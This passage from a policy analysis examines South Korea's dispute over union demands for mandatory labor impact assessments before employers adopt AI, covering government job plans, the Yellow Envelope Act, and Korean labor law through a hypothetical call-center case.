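Opponents also argue that companies slowed down in Korea will build elsewhere, making the country less competitive. ITIF notes that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, and that Korean labor costs have been rising faster than productivity. Korean output per hour is only 70 to 75 percent of the American level, and its growth has slowed from more than 3 percent a year in the early 2000s to about 1 percent. Bang considers AI essential for an economy so dependent on exports. Lee Jong-wha (2026), an economist at Korea University, told a seminar in Tokyo that Korea's potential growth was projected to fall below 1 percent by the 2040s.

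But ITIF's own evidence shows that unions and automation can coexist. Korea has the world's highest density of industrial robots, about 1,012 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, and it got there with strong unions in its car plants. Park Sang-man's account of earlier, negotiated automation fits this history. The history does not prove that negotiation is harmless now, because China is automating much faster than it did then, but it does mean that the existence of a procedure is not enough to make the threat to move abroad credible. A few months of study would matter little to a factory meant to run for decades, but an open-ended right to refuse robots might well determine where the next factory goes.

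The argument also applies much more to some industries than others. A carmaker can choose between Ulsan and the US state of Georgia, but a restaurant or nursing home has to stay near its customers. Services employ about two-thirds of Korean workers, and ITIF identifies low productivity in services as a main cause of the national slowdown. Delay in services would hold back the country's productivity without sending many jobs overseas.

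It is uncertain how much productivity is at stake. Oh Sam-il of the Bank of Korea told the National Assembly forum that AI had cut working hours by about 1.5, but that workers had mostly taken the time as leisure and output had not risen. He put AI's contribution to overall productivity at about 1 percent. His data go back three years, so they largely describe weaker tools than companies can buy today. Chang (2026) argues in *Korea betting on AI to fix productivity will make problem worse* that the country's productivity problem is structural and that AI will not solve it. If Chang is right, a pause for assessment would give up less than ITIF fears. According to The Korea Times, Park adds that company finances are driving the boom in factory robots as much as the technology is, with car groups apparently selling subsidiaries to raise cash for AI.

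### Job seekers and other outsiders

ITIF argues that unions protect their members, and that most Korean workers do not belong to one. Nearly 72 percent of public-sector workers are unionized, while most young and temporary workers are not. On this argument, rules that slow adoption would preserve the jobs of people who are already well paid and delay the growth of new ones. An expert quoted by The Korea Times in May said that secure employees who can use AI will become more productive, while those without secure jobs will fall further behind. Sohn also warned that large bonuses at rich companies would widen differences in pay.

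This is a serious objection to giving existing employees a veto, since they could use it to protect their own jobs at the expense of new hires. An assessment without a veto can have the same bias if it only asks what happens to current staff, but the rules could easily require an estimate of future hiring too. The OECD result on young workers also undercuts the assumption that quicker adoption would help them. Slow and fast transitions could each hurt different outsiders.

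The KCTU can reply that its July strike was for outsiders, and that 407 subcontractor unions asked to bargain with the companies above them on the day the Yellow Envelope Act took effect. This answers the charge with respect to subcontracted workers, but not people looking for their first job.

The employers' own proposal, easier hiring and dismissal, might open more regular jobs to young people. It would also make it cheaper to dismiss workers whom AI replaced, so it would be much easier to defend if combined with the retraining and income support that ITIF recommends. Bang doubts that retraining can help that much. Carriage drivers of 120 years ago often found work in the car industry, but he considers a comparable move nearly impossible today because an unskilled worker from a declining industry would need to become an AI specialist.

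### A shrinking workforce

The OECD expects Korea's working-age population to fall further by 2060 than that of any other country in Bang's comparison, and Bang concludes that AI's replacement of labor is not necessarily a bad thing. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) find in *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* that East Asian policymakers similarly see AI as a workforce strategy rather than a threat.

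In the long run this is probably the best reason not to obstruct automation in general, and the unions have not directly answered it on record. But a national shortage of workers in 2050 won't help a parts handler who loses a job in 2028, and the vacancies may be in another city or need other skills. Bang himself expects mass unemployment in declining industries and a chronic shortage of skilled workers in new ones. So far, only about a quarter of small Korean firms with labor shortages have said generative AI helped make up for the missing workers.

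The demographic argument is therefore a reason not to block robots where employers can't find workers, but it is a weak objection to studying the robots' effects. An assessment could help an employer show that a job was hard to fill. Kim Jun-ha, like Park Sang-man, wants robots to start in harsh workplaces such as shipyards, where he has heard workers say they hope their children never do the same job.

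## The government's position and what it has done since

The government has not publicly accepted or rejected the KCTU's request. After Lee told the federation's leaders in April that there was no need for excessive fear about AI job losses, his ministers continued with their own policy. They want companies to adopt AI quickly while the state monitors the labor market, retrains people and strengthens the safety net. They also want unions and employers to settle disputes through social dialogue. None of the measures they have announced requires anyone to study an AI system's effects on workers before an employer adopts it.

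### Fast adoption and shared costs

The government was already pushing for faster AI adoption before the April meeting. In February 2026 a presidential committee and the science ministry published the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, which describes AI as a key means of restoring economic growth and aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Three of the plan's twelve strategic fields are about spreading AI through industry, public services and the regions, and another is about reforming regulation. A compulsory assessment would add a step to adoption, which the plan is meant to speed up.

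On 19 March, Lee told the Economic, Social and Labor Council that workers should concede some of the labor flexibility companies want, The Korea Times reported in *Lee emphasizes worker acceptance in labor flexibility push*. In return, the state would strengthen the safety net, and the companies that gained from the flexibility would pay for it. He said that nobody could force this on workers, because that would be unfair.

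Economists call this combination "flexicurity", and Denmark is the usual example. It protects workers' income and their chances of finding another job, but not their current job. If people who lose their jobs can count on support and retraining, the state has less reason to examine every purchase that might eliminate a job. However, workers could lose their job security years before the safety net was strong enough to replace it. Lee's condition that workers must accept the change also gives the KCTU an argument, because workers can hardly accept a change they haven't been told about.

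Labor minister Kim Young-hoon, who led the KCTU in the early 2010s, took a more generous position at the International Labour Conference in Geneva on 10 June. Sohn Kyung-shik asked there the same day for looser protection of regular workers. *Kim Young-hoon calls for new social contract* (Kim Yong-hun, 2026) reports that the minister wanted companies to share the benefits of AI with workers, subcontractors and local communities. He called this a new social contract for the AI era, and conceded that no one could yet say exactly what it should look like.

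The minister was more specific at a forum in Seoul on 14 July. According to Kwon Seo-ah of iNews24, he argued that the enormous profits from AI do not belong to companies alone, because the state had contributed tax breaks, electricity and water, subcontractors' employees had done part of the work, and some communities had lived through conflicts over new transmission towers. This is close to Yang's argument in February that the public had a claim on the wealth AI produces. The minister and the KCTU therefore largely agree on distributing the gains. They differ more on who should have a say before a company adopts the technology, which the minister mostly left to social dialogue.

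He also promised not to use dialogue to reach conclusions set in advance. The ministry planned to publish a green paper, a document that raises questions for public discussion, and then consult labor, employers, academics, young people and non-union workers. Someone could still propose compulsory assessments in that process.

At a National Assembly forum on 20 May, a law professor at Yonsei University proposed another idea, "algorithm audits", according to Asia Business Daily's *Discussion Needed on Both AI Advancement and Protection of Citizens' Rights*. These would check whether an organization builds and uses its AI systems according to its own principles, with outside oversight of the risks. Like the KCTU's assessments, the audits would examine particular systems, but they would not necessarily cover jobs. Gong Jin-ho, a science ministry official, told the forum that his ministry was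 working with the labor ministry to analyze AI's effects on employment. This is research on the labor market, so staff at a particular company could not learn from it what to expect there.

### The expert forum and the AI committee

The labor ministry began preparing its policy in November 2025, before the dispute over Hyundai's robots. It set up a forum of 12 experts on employment, labor, regions and industries, due to meet twice a month until March 2026. MLex's *South Korea launches forum to assess AI, carbon-neutrality impacts on labor market* (2025) reports that they were to assess how AI and the move to carbon neutrality would affect the labor market and discuss how to limit the harm. The ministry would use their discussions to write a medium- to long-term roadmap. The forum advised the ministry and had no power over employers.

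The Economic, Social and Labor Council set up the AI transition committee in March, with unions and employers taking part. Kim Ji-hyung, the council's chair, said the committee would deal with practical effects in workplaces. In The Korea Times' *Tripartite council puts AI at top of agenda as robot fears grow*, he listed job insecurity, new kinds of work, retraining, the safety net and ways to share productivity gains. He also wanted clear rules on who is responsible when an AI-driven system causes an accident. The committee's starting agenda is 12 questions that a research group at the council drew up in 2025.

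This agenda is broad enough to include mandatory assessments, and the FKTU could raise them there. Any agreement would bind companies only if it became law or individual employers consented to it. Lee told the council he hoped it would not rush, though in January he had told workers to adapt to AI quickly. The talks could easily fall behind the technology.

### What the July plan measures

On 9 July the government adopted its first basic plan for employment stability in industrial transition, which covers both AI and the shift to a low-carbon economy. The labor ministry prepared it with other ministries under a law that calls for such plans. NewsTomato's *AI발 일자리 충격에…성과공유형 성장펀드 '6000억 추가' 조성* (2026) lists seven principles that labor, management and government had drawn up for the plan. They concern constant monitoring of the labor market, job creation, training, cooperation between people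 and AI, sharing the gains, the safety net and more social dialogue. None of them gives workers a role in deciding whether to adopt an AI system.

The prime minister's office said people should see AI as a partner that works alongside them, not a replacement, according to MLex's *South Korea adopts job security support plan amid AI, green transition* (2026). But Park Da-hae's *5년안 100만명 AI 직업훈련…정부, 일자리 충격 선제 대응* (2026) reports that, according to the government's own analysis, AI is already beginning to replace people in simple, repetitive work as the technology advances to agents that make their own decisions and to physical AI, which controls machines such as robots. On this point, the government is closer to the unions than Lee's remark about fear suggests.

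The plan includes an AI exposure map and a new Korean index of AI exposure. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or assist, so a high score does not mean anyone will lose a job. The ministry also plans to publish a job map of the industrial transition. Officials could use these tools to decide where to offer training first. Workers could look up their occupations, but they would not learn what AI their employer plans to buy.

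The best-known part of the plan is a "canary dashboard", named after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. It copies a tool from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab that tracks AI's effects on jobs. The Korean version would monitor highly exposed occupations for warning signs in real time. Financial News' *'AI Shock' Job Dashboard to Be Launched* (2026) reports that the ministry hopes to start it in the second half of 2027, and by 2028 at the latest. Hyundai plans to mass-produce Atlas, the robot that started the dispute, in 2028, so the dashboard may launch in the same year.

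A dashboard can show a problem only after jobs or hiring have begun to change. It is still useful, because the government can't help people it doesn't know about. A ministry official said that experts and people on the ground had stressed "watching" above all, and that the ministry would identify real changes quickly, share them with the public and fix weak points in its policies. The ministry would therefore respond to a warning by changing its own programs, and the employers whose decisions caused the problem would have no new obligation.

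Under the plan, the ministry wants to assess employment impacts in at-risk industries before the damage happens, with some assessments using a one-year horizon and others a five-year horizon. A new committee on employment stability would then tailor the government's response to each sector. These assessments are the plan's closest match to the KCTU's request in timing. However, they would examine whole industries, so a parts handler would not learn from them whether a robot was coming to a particular assembly line.

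The ministry would also have to reverse the decline in advance assessments, which have fallen to about a tenth of the total. The share was 26.5 percent between 2013 and 2019, according to an Electronic Times editorial, which said the system had lost its original purpose. If the state usually starts assessing its own policies too late, even though it controls their timetable, it would need a much better procedure to assess private companies' purchases in time.

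### Training, income and the unpaid bill

The largest commitment in the July plan, AI training for at least a million people between 2026 and 2030, may be less ambitious than it sounds. According to NewsTomato, Kim Young-hoon told the National Assembly on 12 August that 196,000 people had taken AI courses in the first half of the year, three times as many as a year earlier. If the ministry counts the same courses toward its target and enrollment stays at that rate, it will reach a million around the middle of 2028. The number of participants is also a poor measure of how many people will find or keep work because of the training.

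The government wants to extend employment insurance next year to workers without an ordinary employment contract, such as delivery riders. It would base coverage on their income rather than on whether they work at least 15 hours a week. This could help people who would benefit little from a workplace assessment because they work for several companies or have no union to act on the results.

The ministry has been more cautious about making up for lost wages. According to Financial News' *Discussion on Ways to Offset Wages Cut by AI* (2026), the ministry cited two foreign examples. Denmark is discussing insurance that would cover 30 to 50 percent of the fall in pay after someone changes jobs, and Germany supports workers who lose their jobs as coal power ends. The ministry said it could not offer a solution in the short term and would leave the matter to social dialogue. A ministry official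 said the talks would consider whether compensation was necessary at all, and would also cover a basic income, which people would receive whether or not they worked.

The government has not decided how to pay for the plan, and a ministry official told the Hankyoreh that it had not yet set an overall budget. Jung Heung-jun, a professor of business administration at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, welcomed the plan's safety net but said the government should consider new sources of money, such as a tax on robots or digital services. Lee had said in March that the companies that benefit should pay, but the plan doesn't charge them. Workers therefore can't yet rely on the security that Lee offered in exchange for flexibility.

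To share the gains, the government will double the part of its National Growth Fund that is open to the public, from 600 billion won to 1.2 trillion won. That is less than 1 percent of the fund, which is to invest more than 150 trillion won in AI, chips and other advanced industries over five years. Suppliers may benefit more from another change, which would let an existing cooperation fund pay to retrain their workers and keep them employed. This could help the subcontractors' employees who now do the work that Hyundai showed Atlas doing.

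The plan gives ITIF more of what it wanted than it gives the KCTU. The government has promised the training and the data on displacement that the institute asked for in March, and has opened talks on income support. The discussion of a basic income would disappoint ITIF most.

### A survey that left out workers

The National Information Society Agency expects to publish its managers-only survey of AI's effects on society in December 2026. At a parliamentary audit on 15 October, lawmaker Kim Sun-min revealed that the agency had originally planned to survey workers too. The agency dropped workers from the final design, according to Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea.

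Leaving workers out weakens the survey on questions that managers can't answer well. A personnel manager knows how many people the company plans to hire, but is a poor source on whether a new system has made the work faster, more closely watched or more stressful. Managers may also have reasons to play down job cuts they have not yet announced. The gap is serious because the government relies on monitoring, in place of rules for employers, to protect workers.

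Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at the science ministry, promised to hold a meeting in December to increase labor's participation and to set up a proper system for managing the work. But he did not promise to add workers to the current survey, and its results come out the same month, so labor's views could improve the next round at best. The proposed budget for that round next year is 430 million won, 14 percent less than this year's.

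### How far this meets the KCTU's request

The KCTU asked for a mandatory assessment when someone adopts AI. The government's measures instead apply to occupations, industries and people who have already lost work or income. They would not address the dispute over Glean at GM Korea, which is about surveillance rather than lost jobs. The canary dashboard would not detect it, and the training budget would not help. An assessment that covered working conditions could have identified the problem before the tool was introduced.

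The government's approach works better for job seekers. If companies stop hiring young people for certain jobs, each company's assessment may show no harm to its current staff, while national data could reveal the combined effect. The government's approach also avoids the delays that employers and ITIF fear, because employers would not have to wait for an assessment result.

These are good reasons to have monitoring and a safety net, but not to reject assessments, because a country could easily have both. The exposure index might make assessments cheaper, because the government could use it to require them only for systems that affect many workers in highly exposed occupations. This would spare a small shop that buys an accounting program. No one in the government or the KCTU is known to have proposed this. The index would miss harms such as surveillance, so exposure could not be the only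 test.

No minister is on record explaining why workers should not receive the information earlier. The government's position is that social dialogue should decide such matters. It could also argue that forecasts for a single workplace are too unreliable, or that companies would treat them as paperwork. Kim Young-hoon said in July that the ministry would review changes in workplaces every year and develop the plan with labor and management, so a later version could include assessments.

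### Other disputes take over

After April, the KCTU put most of its effort into other demands. Its general strike in July was about making large companies bargain with their subcontractors' workers, and there is no record that labor impact assessments were among the demands. Hyundai's workers struck over humanoid robots that month, but that was a separate dispute at one company.

The government's plans for chips and AI then set off a new dispute over working hours and contracts. On 29 June it announced a group of "megaprojects" centered on a semiconductor cluster in the Gwangju region. By the end of July officials were considering exemptions from four labor rules in the projects' special zones, according to *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash* (Yi Whan-woo, 2026). The exemptions would let chip researchers work more than 52 hours a week and let employers keep people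 on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two. Companies could also use agency workers in more kinds of jobs and calculate average working hours over six months instead of one.

The KCTU said that zones built on such terms would not produce good jobs or jobs with a future, and the FKTU warned that the exceptions would become the norm. The labor ministry replied that it had only briefed lawmakers on various groups' demands and that the government had not adopted any of them. The four-year contracts would be one way to address Lee's complaint in April about employers who dismiss people just before the two-year limit. To the unions, the proposal also showed how flexibility might arrive before the stronger safety net Lee had said should come with it.

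On 3 September, both federations asked Lee to settle the zones' labor issues through social dialogue. Han Ye-seop of Pressian reports from the presidential spokesperson's briefing that Lee named AI's effects on labor as one of the national tasks that unions, employers and the government should solve together. He welcomed the KCTU's internal debate on returning to social dialogue and asked both federations to take part. The spokesperson did not mention compulsory assessments. KCTU leaders had asked Lee for a government rule five months earlier, and he had now directed them to the council again.

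On 15 September, Kim Young-hoon proposed one-off talks on the zones, and two days later the KCTU agreed to join. Kim Da-woon (2026) notes in *민주노총, 메가특구 사회적 대화 참여키로* that these were its first three-way talks with employers and the government since the pandemic negotiations of 2020. The KCTU had wanted talks that did not assume any exemptions. It said it needed to take part to oppose the weakening of workers' rights, so joining the talks did not yet mean returning to the council.

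### The KCTU's undecided return

On 7 October, the leadership asked delegates to approve a broader return. According to Lee Kkot-mam of the news site Chamsesang, the motion required the government to first agree to consensus decision-making on the council, guaranteed seats for industrial unions such as the Metal Workers, and a new name for the council. The KCTU would then join and take part in making laws and policies.

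Some delegates wanted the KCTU to quit the talks on the megaproject zones. Kim Mi-ok, who leads the union branch at Hyundai Glovis, the carmaker's logistics affiliate, supported an emergency motion to do so. She said that employers and the government were already on the same side and that, by staying, the KCTU would lose both its grounds for opposing the law and the time to fight it. The motion failed to win a majority.

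In the debate on the main proposal, many opponents accepted dialogue but thought the KCTU should first build enough strength in workplaces to avoid having to follow the government's lead. Supporters answered that strikes had changed labor policy without giving the federation enough influence over policy decisions. They also said that bargaining with one company at a time could not solve problems such as industrial transition. That reasoning applies to AI assessments, since only the state can impose them on employers that have no union.

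The delegates never voted. About 1,100 of some 1,766 had registered, but many left after the debate, and by late afternoon the meeting was roughly 90 people short of a quorum. The next day Pressian quoted Yang as saying delegates seemed worried about stepping onto a tilted playing field. On 9 October, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo, Yang gave up the idea of a new vote by mobile phone and said the coming leadership election would show what members wanted.

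The return to the council became the main issue in that election. On 26 October, Yang announced that he was running for a third term and would decide on joining social dialogue as soon as he won, Segye Ilbo reported. By then the KCTU had made no decision beyond the one-off talks.

If the KCTU does return, it will be able to propose the assessments to employers and the government in the AI committee. Its condition that decisions be made by consensus would protect it from agreements its members could not accept, like the one of 1998, but would also let employers block a recommendation for mandatory assessments. If the KCTU stays out, it will have to persuade the ministry or the National Assembly to act without an agreement from the committee.

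## What Korean law already requires

Korean employers already have several duties that a new AI system can trigger. What a labor impact assessment would add depends mostly on timing. The duties with serious penalties begin once an employer changes working conditions or dismisses people. The duties that apply earlier, while a company is still choosing a system, are weak or fall on somebody else.

### Consultation on new technology

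The existing rule closest to the KCTU's request is in the 1997 Act on the Promotion of Employees' Participation and Cooperation. A workplace with at least 30 employees and the power to decide working conditions must have a labor-management council, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2018) explains. Management and workers have equal numbers of seats on the council, which meets every three months.

Article 20 requires the council to discuss new machinery and technology, changes to work processes, and equipment for monitoring workers, among other matters. The council must also discuss the general rules for transferring, retraining or dismissing people for business or technological reasons. An AI agent that answered customers' calls would clearly count as new technology. If managers at GM Korea used Glean to watch their staff, as the union there fears, they would arguably also have to discuss it as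 monitoring equipment.

Management must consult the council about new technology but does not need its approval. Article 21 requires approval only for a shorter list of matters, such as the basic training plan. If the two sides choose to vote on a new system anyway, management must carry out the result. Worker members can also ask for documents before a meeting, except trade secrets, and Article 22 requires management to report its staffing plans.

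An employer that refuses to set up a council faces a fine of up to 10 million won, and one that fails to hold the regular meetings faces up to 2 million. But there is no specific fine for leaving a new AI system off the agenda. The act also does not specify when during a project the discussion must happen, so a manager can raise the subject after signing the contract.

Few Korean workers seem to get this discussion. The OECD's *Seizing the opportunities and managing the risks* cites a survey in which 56.3 percent of workers had no part in discussions about adopting AI at their workplace, and only 6.9 percent said their firm had talked to a union or a labor-management council. Some of the others work in firms too small to be required to have a council, so the figures do not show how many firms broke the law. But they suggest that the duty to consult has had little effect on how companies introduce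 AI.

The KCTU can use this result to argue that workers need a stronger right, while its opponents can use it to argue that the government should enforce the existing one. The OECD advises governments to consider better enforcement of existing rules before writing new ones. However, better enforcement would not help much here unless lawmakers also specified when the discussion must take place and what management must disclose.

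### The impact assessment in the AI Basic Act

Article 35 of the AI Basic Act already says that businesses must "endeavor" to assess how a product or service using "high-impact" AI will affect people's fundamental rights before providing it. A company that skips the assessment is not fined. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give preference to assessed products when they buy high-impact AI.

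Most systems that replace workers would not be high-impact anyway. A high-impact system must be able to significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be used in one of the areas the act lists. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these areas include energy, medical devices and nuclear plants. The entry that matters most to workers covers judgments or evaluations with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". That includes software that ranks job applicants, but not Hyundai's robot Atlas, which would carry car parts and does not evaluate anyone.

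The government can add areas by presidential decree, without going back to the National Assembly, so it could cover some systems that replace workers. But it would still be extending only a duty to make an effort.

Korea's constitution protects the right to work, but the Constitutional Court held in 2002 that this right does not entitle anyone to keep a particular job. A union lawyer might still argue that losing a job affects a fundamental right, but the ruling makes that argument weak. The argument also would not help if the system is outside the listed areas.

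The duty also often falls on the wrong company. The law firm Shin & Kim explains in *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) that the act regulates AI developers and businesses that use AI to provide products or services. An employer that buys software for its own office is usually just a customer. The developer may understand how the system works, but it doesn't know how many jobs the employer plans to cut.

Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, judges that the AI Basic Act leans toward promoting the AI industry. He points to Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which gives people rights over decisions that AI makes about them. A worker denied a promotion by an algorithm could ask for an explanation under this article, but a worker whose tasks the algorithm took over would have nothing to challenge, because managers made the decision to buy the software.

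### Assessments and reports to the state

The employment impact assessment comes from Article 13 of the Framework Act on Employment Policy. Yoon Yun-gyu of the Korea Labor Institute described its scope in *고용영향평가제도의 안착을 기대하며* (2010), soon after the National Assembly adopted it. The state studies policies that a government agency asks it to examine or that the Employment Policy Deliberative Council selects. Officials are then supposed to use the results when they design or run the policy, but the article places no duty on employers.

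Extending the procedure to private companies would change the character of the act. Article 3 directs the state to respect employers' autonomy in managing their workforce, according to a Japanese translation by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, *雇用政策基本法* (2019). But the act covers more people than most labor laws do, because Article 2 defines workers to include people who want a job. An assessment based on that definition would have to consider job seekers as well as current staff.

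The state could already use Article 13 to examine some AI adoption indirectly. The AI Basic Act, as amended in January 2026, has an article on helping to pay for AI products and services (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). If the government subsidized AI agents for small companies, the subsidy would be a public policy, and the labor ministry could study its effect on jobs before any money went out.

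Article 33 of the employment policy act applies to private employers and explicitly mentions automation. An employer must tell the local employment office about a large change in its workforce that results from automating or expanding production facilities, or from shrinking the business. The duty begins when 30 people leave within a month at a workplace with fewer than 300 employees, or 10 percent of the workforce at a larger one. An employer that does not report faces an administrative fine. The report goes to officials, who can prepare help for people losing their jobs, but workers have no say in it. Because the duty is based on departures, a company does not have to report that it has stopped hiring.

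The July 2026 plan is based on a separate law, the Act on Support for Employment Stability Following Industrial Transition, in force since April 2024. The act makes the labor ministry responsible for planning for industrial change and supporting the employers and workers it affects. A company can seek help with retraining, but it does not have to study the effects of a new system or reach an agreement with its staff before adopting it.

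### Bargaining under the Yellow Envelope Act

In March 2026, unions gained a possible way to challenge AI adoption itself. Until then, the Trade Union Act defined a labor dispute as a disagreement over working conditions such as wages, hours and dismissal. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that whether to restructure a company was a high-level management decision and, in principle, outside collective bargaining, so strikes against such decisions were usually unlawful.

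The Yellow Envelope Act changed the definition of labor disputes in Article 2(5) to include disagreements over business decisions "that affect working conditions", over workers' status, and over an employer's clear breach of a collective agreement (Shin & Kim, *개정 '노란봉투법' 시행령 및 고용노동부 해석지침이 확정되었습니다*, 2026). Read literally, the definition would cover a dispute over a decision to replace call center staff with software.

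The labor ministry reads the amended law much more narrowly. It had to address the question in July, when a union wanted to bargain with Samsung Electronics over the company's plans for chip plants in the southwestern Honam region. Labor minister Kim Young-hoon said that treating a large corporate investment as a labor dispute went against the law's purpose, Financial News reported. The next day, the newspaper reported that the government would fill gaps in its February guidance with more detailed standards and examples.

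The resulting guidance of 3 September excludes the adoption of AI and automated equipment from labor disputes, along with decisions to build or move a factory and to buy or sell a business. Shin Ji-hoon (2026) reports in *'N% 성과급' 쟁의 대상서 제외···재계 "배치전환 우려 여전"* that employers were still uneasy because they might have to bargain over the redeployment that followed.

The ministry's reading is guidance that does not bind the courts, and its legal force is disputed. A judge could decide that a plan to remove half the jobs in a department is the kind of business decision lawmakers meant the act to cover. There is no known ruling yet on whether adopting AI is itself a labor dispute. The labor relations commissions, which handle complaints about bargaining and dismissal, have been dealing with another part of the act, on who counts as an employer. They have told most main contractors to bargain with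 subcontractors' workers at least over safety or the working environment, according to the Shin & Kim lawyer Yang Ju-yeol (2026) in *'근로조건 영향 없는' 경영상 결정은 교섭 대상 아니다?*.

Yang Ju-yeol doubts that anyone can separate a business decision from its consequences as neatly as the ministry does. A company normally considers what will happen to the staff before it decides to build a factory or sell a division. If a union opposes a project, refuses all transfers to it and demands a veto over new hiring, it is hard to say whether the union wants to bargain over the project or over its effects on jobs. Yang wants clearer limits to protect management, since an employer that unlawfully refuses to bargain commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won.

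His argument could also help unions. If managers justify buying an AI system by the number of salaries it will save, they already expect working conditions to change when they approve the purchase, so a union could reasonably demand talks about those jobs at once. The union would still need proof of what management expected, which a compulsory assessment could supply.

As Kim Sang-yu describes it, the guidance also leaves room for bargaining over the health and safety effects of new working methods. This matters when AI keeps people in their jobs but makes the work faster or more stressful.

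### Dismissals and changes in working conditions

Korean workers have much stronger protection once an employer tries to dismiss them. Article 24 of the Labor Standards Act covers dismissals for business reasons at companies with five or more employees. Under the English text in KLRI's *Labor Standards Act* (2024), the employer must have an "urgent managerial necessity", make every effort to avoid dismissals, and use fair criteria to choose whom to dismiss. It must also notify the majority union, or a representative of most of the employees, at least 50 days ahead and consult them in good faith, but it does not need their agreement.

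The requirement of urgent necessity is the most important obstacle to replacing people with AI. Since a 1991 ruling, the Supreme Court has not limited it to companies close to bankruptcy, but the employer still has to show that cutting jobs is objectively reasonable. A company losing customers to cheaper, automated rivals could probably show this, while a profitable company that only wanted to save on salaries would find it much harder.

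Workers who believe they were unfairly dismissed have three months to complain to a labor relations commission, which can order the employer to reinstate them. If the employer ignores the order, the commission can charge it up to 30 million won at a time, twice a year for two years. The maximum total, 120 million won, is less than Hyundai reportedly spends on one production worker in a year, so the reinstatement order deters a large company more than the charge does.

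Under Article 25, an employer that wants to fill the same job within three years of dismissing people must first offer it to them, if they want to return. This protection could become important if companies replace people too quickly. But if the new job is supervising an AI system, the employer could argue that it is no longer the same work.

Under Korean law, an employer needs the consent of the majority union, or of most of the workers if there is no such union, to change its written employment rules to workers' disadvantage. AI might lead to such a change, for example if a company wants to change its pay rules because software now does the more skilled part of a job. An employer would probably not need consent to speed up work without changing the written rules. The OECD notes that it is uncertain how AI adoption affects working conditions and what this means for employers' duty to consult.

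### The AI job protection bill

In February 2026, during the argument over Hyundai's robots, Choi Eun-seok and ten other members of the conservative opposition People Power Party submitted an amendment on AI and jobs. It would require the national AI strategy to address "protecting workers' job security and supporting their ...", according to HRD's *South Korea pushes AI job protection bill*. The lawmakers argued that AI had begun to replace skilled professionals as well as people in repetitive jobs. An aide said the bill had been in preparation for years and mentioned the ordering machines that have replaced staff in service businesses.

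The bill would give the state a planning duty but require nothing of employers. Article 6 of the AI Basic Act already requires the science minister to draw up a national AI plan with other ministries every three years, as Shin & Kim explained in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). A section on jobs in such a plan could lead to more training or better unemployment support. But the government has since adopted a job security plan without this bill, so passing the bill would now add little. Its sponsorship does show that people beyond the unions and their usual allies are concerned about AI and jobs.

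### A call center in a company of 300

Suppose a company has 300 regular employees, 60 of whom answer customers' calls. Management wants to buy an AI agent that will handle routine questions and do the work of 40 of the call staff. While it compares suppliers, the company has no duty to estimate the effect on jobs. The labor ministry has no reason to carry out an employment impact assessment either, because this is a private purchase.

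The AI Basic Act mainly governs how the company treats its callers. A business that offers customers a service based on generative AI must tell them so in advance. The company would probably count as such a business, so callers would have a firmer right to know about the AI agent than the workers it was replacing. A business that fails to tell its customers can face an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, although the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

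With 300 employees, the company must have a labor-management council, and the council should discuss the AI agent. But if management signs the contract in January and the council next meets in March, the worker members will be discussing a system the company has already bought. They can ask for the staffing plan but can't stop the purchase, and the company risks no specific fine if nobody raises the subject.

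If the ministry's guidance is right, a union at the company could not force talks on whether to buy the agent. It could demand talks on transfers, hours and job security after management announced that it would cut 40 positions. The union would have a weaker claim if management had told staff only that "some duties may change", even if the board had already seen the figure of 40.

The company's obligations depend on how it removes the jobs. If it dismisses 40 people, it has to prove urgent necessity, look for alternatives and give their representatives 50 days' notice. It must also report the plan to the labor minister if it dismisses at least 30 people, or 10 percent of its workforce, within a month. If it dismissed them in two rounds of 20, far enough apart, it would not have to file the report, but the other conditions would still apply.

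The company could more easily stop replacing people who leave and let fixed-term contracts expire. Article 24 would not apply because nobody would have been dismissed, although courts protect some fixed-term workers who had good reason to expect renewal. Over a year or two, the call center could shrink from 60 people to 20 without a formal layoff. The former staff would also have no claim to be rehired first if the AI agent worked badly.

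Moving the 40 people to other departments would preserve their employment, but the company would need a justifiable reason for each transfer. Transfers would give the union the most to negotiate over, including training, pay in the new jobs and who has to move. An early study would help both sides because they would know how many suitable vacancies there were.

The call center's workers would be worse off if an outside contractor employed them. The company could reduce the contract and leave the dismissals to the contractor, which could cite the lost business as its urgent necessity. Under the Yellow Envelope Act, the company might have to bargain with the contractor's workers if it had real and specific control over their working conditions. Kim Sang-yu warns that this can happen when a client's AI system assigns or evaluates a contractor's staff. The workers would have a weaker argument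 if an AI agent only took calls in their place, because it would not direct their work.

The AI agent might pass the 20 remaining workers only the calls it could not handle, many of them from angry customers. If the system also scored their performance in ways that affected their pay or jobs, it might count as high-impact AI, and the council should discuss it as monitoring equipment. The company might also need consent to collect personal data. The OECD reports that in Korean workplaces the union's agreement counts as this consent, or, if there is no union, the agreement of more than half the workers. None of these protections for scoring would apply to the harder calls.

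### The gap that remains

The company never had to assess in writing how the AI agent would affect jobs and working conditions, or show workers such an assessment before buying the agent. A compulsory labor impact assessment would fill this gap. Existing law gives workers considerable protection against dismissal but does little about outsourced work or jobs left unfilled when workers leave, so the assessment would need to cover both.

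Lawmakers could amend Article 20 of the employee participation act to require management to give the council a written estimate before signing a contract, with a fine for failing to do so. This would use councils that companies already have, so no new system would be needed, and the employer would still make the final decision. But workplaces with fewer than 30 employees would be left out, and the council's worker members might not have the expertise to question the figures.

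Making the AI Basic Act's assessment compulsory would be a poorer fit, because lawmakers would also have to add effects on employment, widen the list of high-impact systems and extend the duty to employers that use AI internally. Changing "endeavor" to "must" alone would mostly produce more paperwork for AI suppliers, and the call center's staff would still learn of the plan when management chose to announce it.

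## Whether AI is reducing employment in Korea

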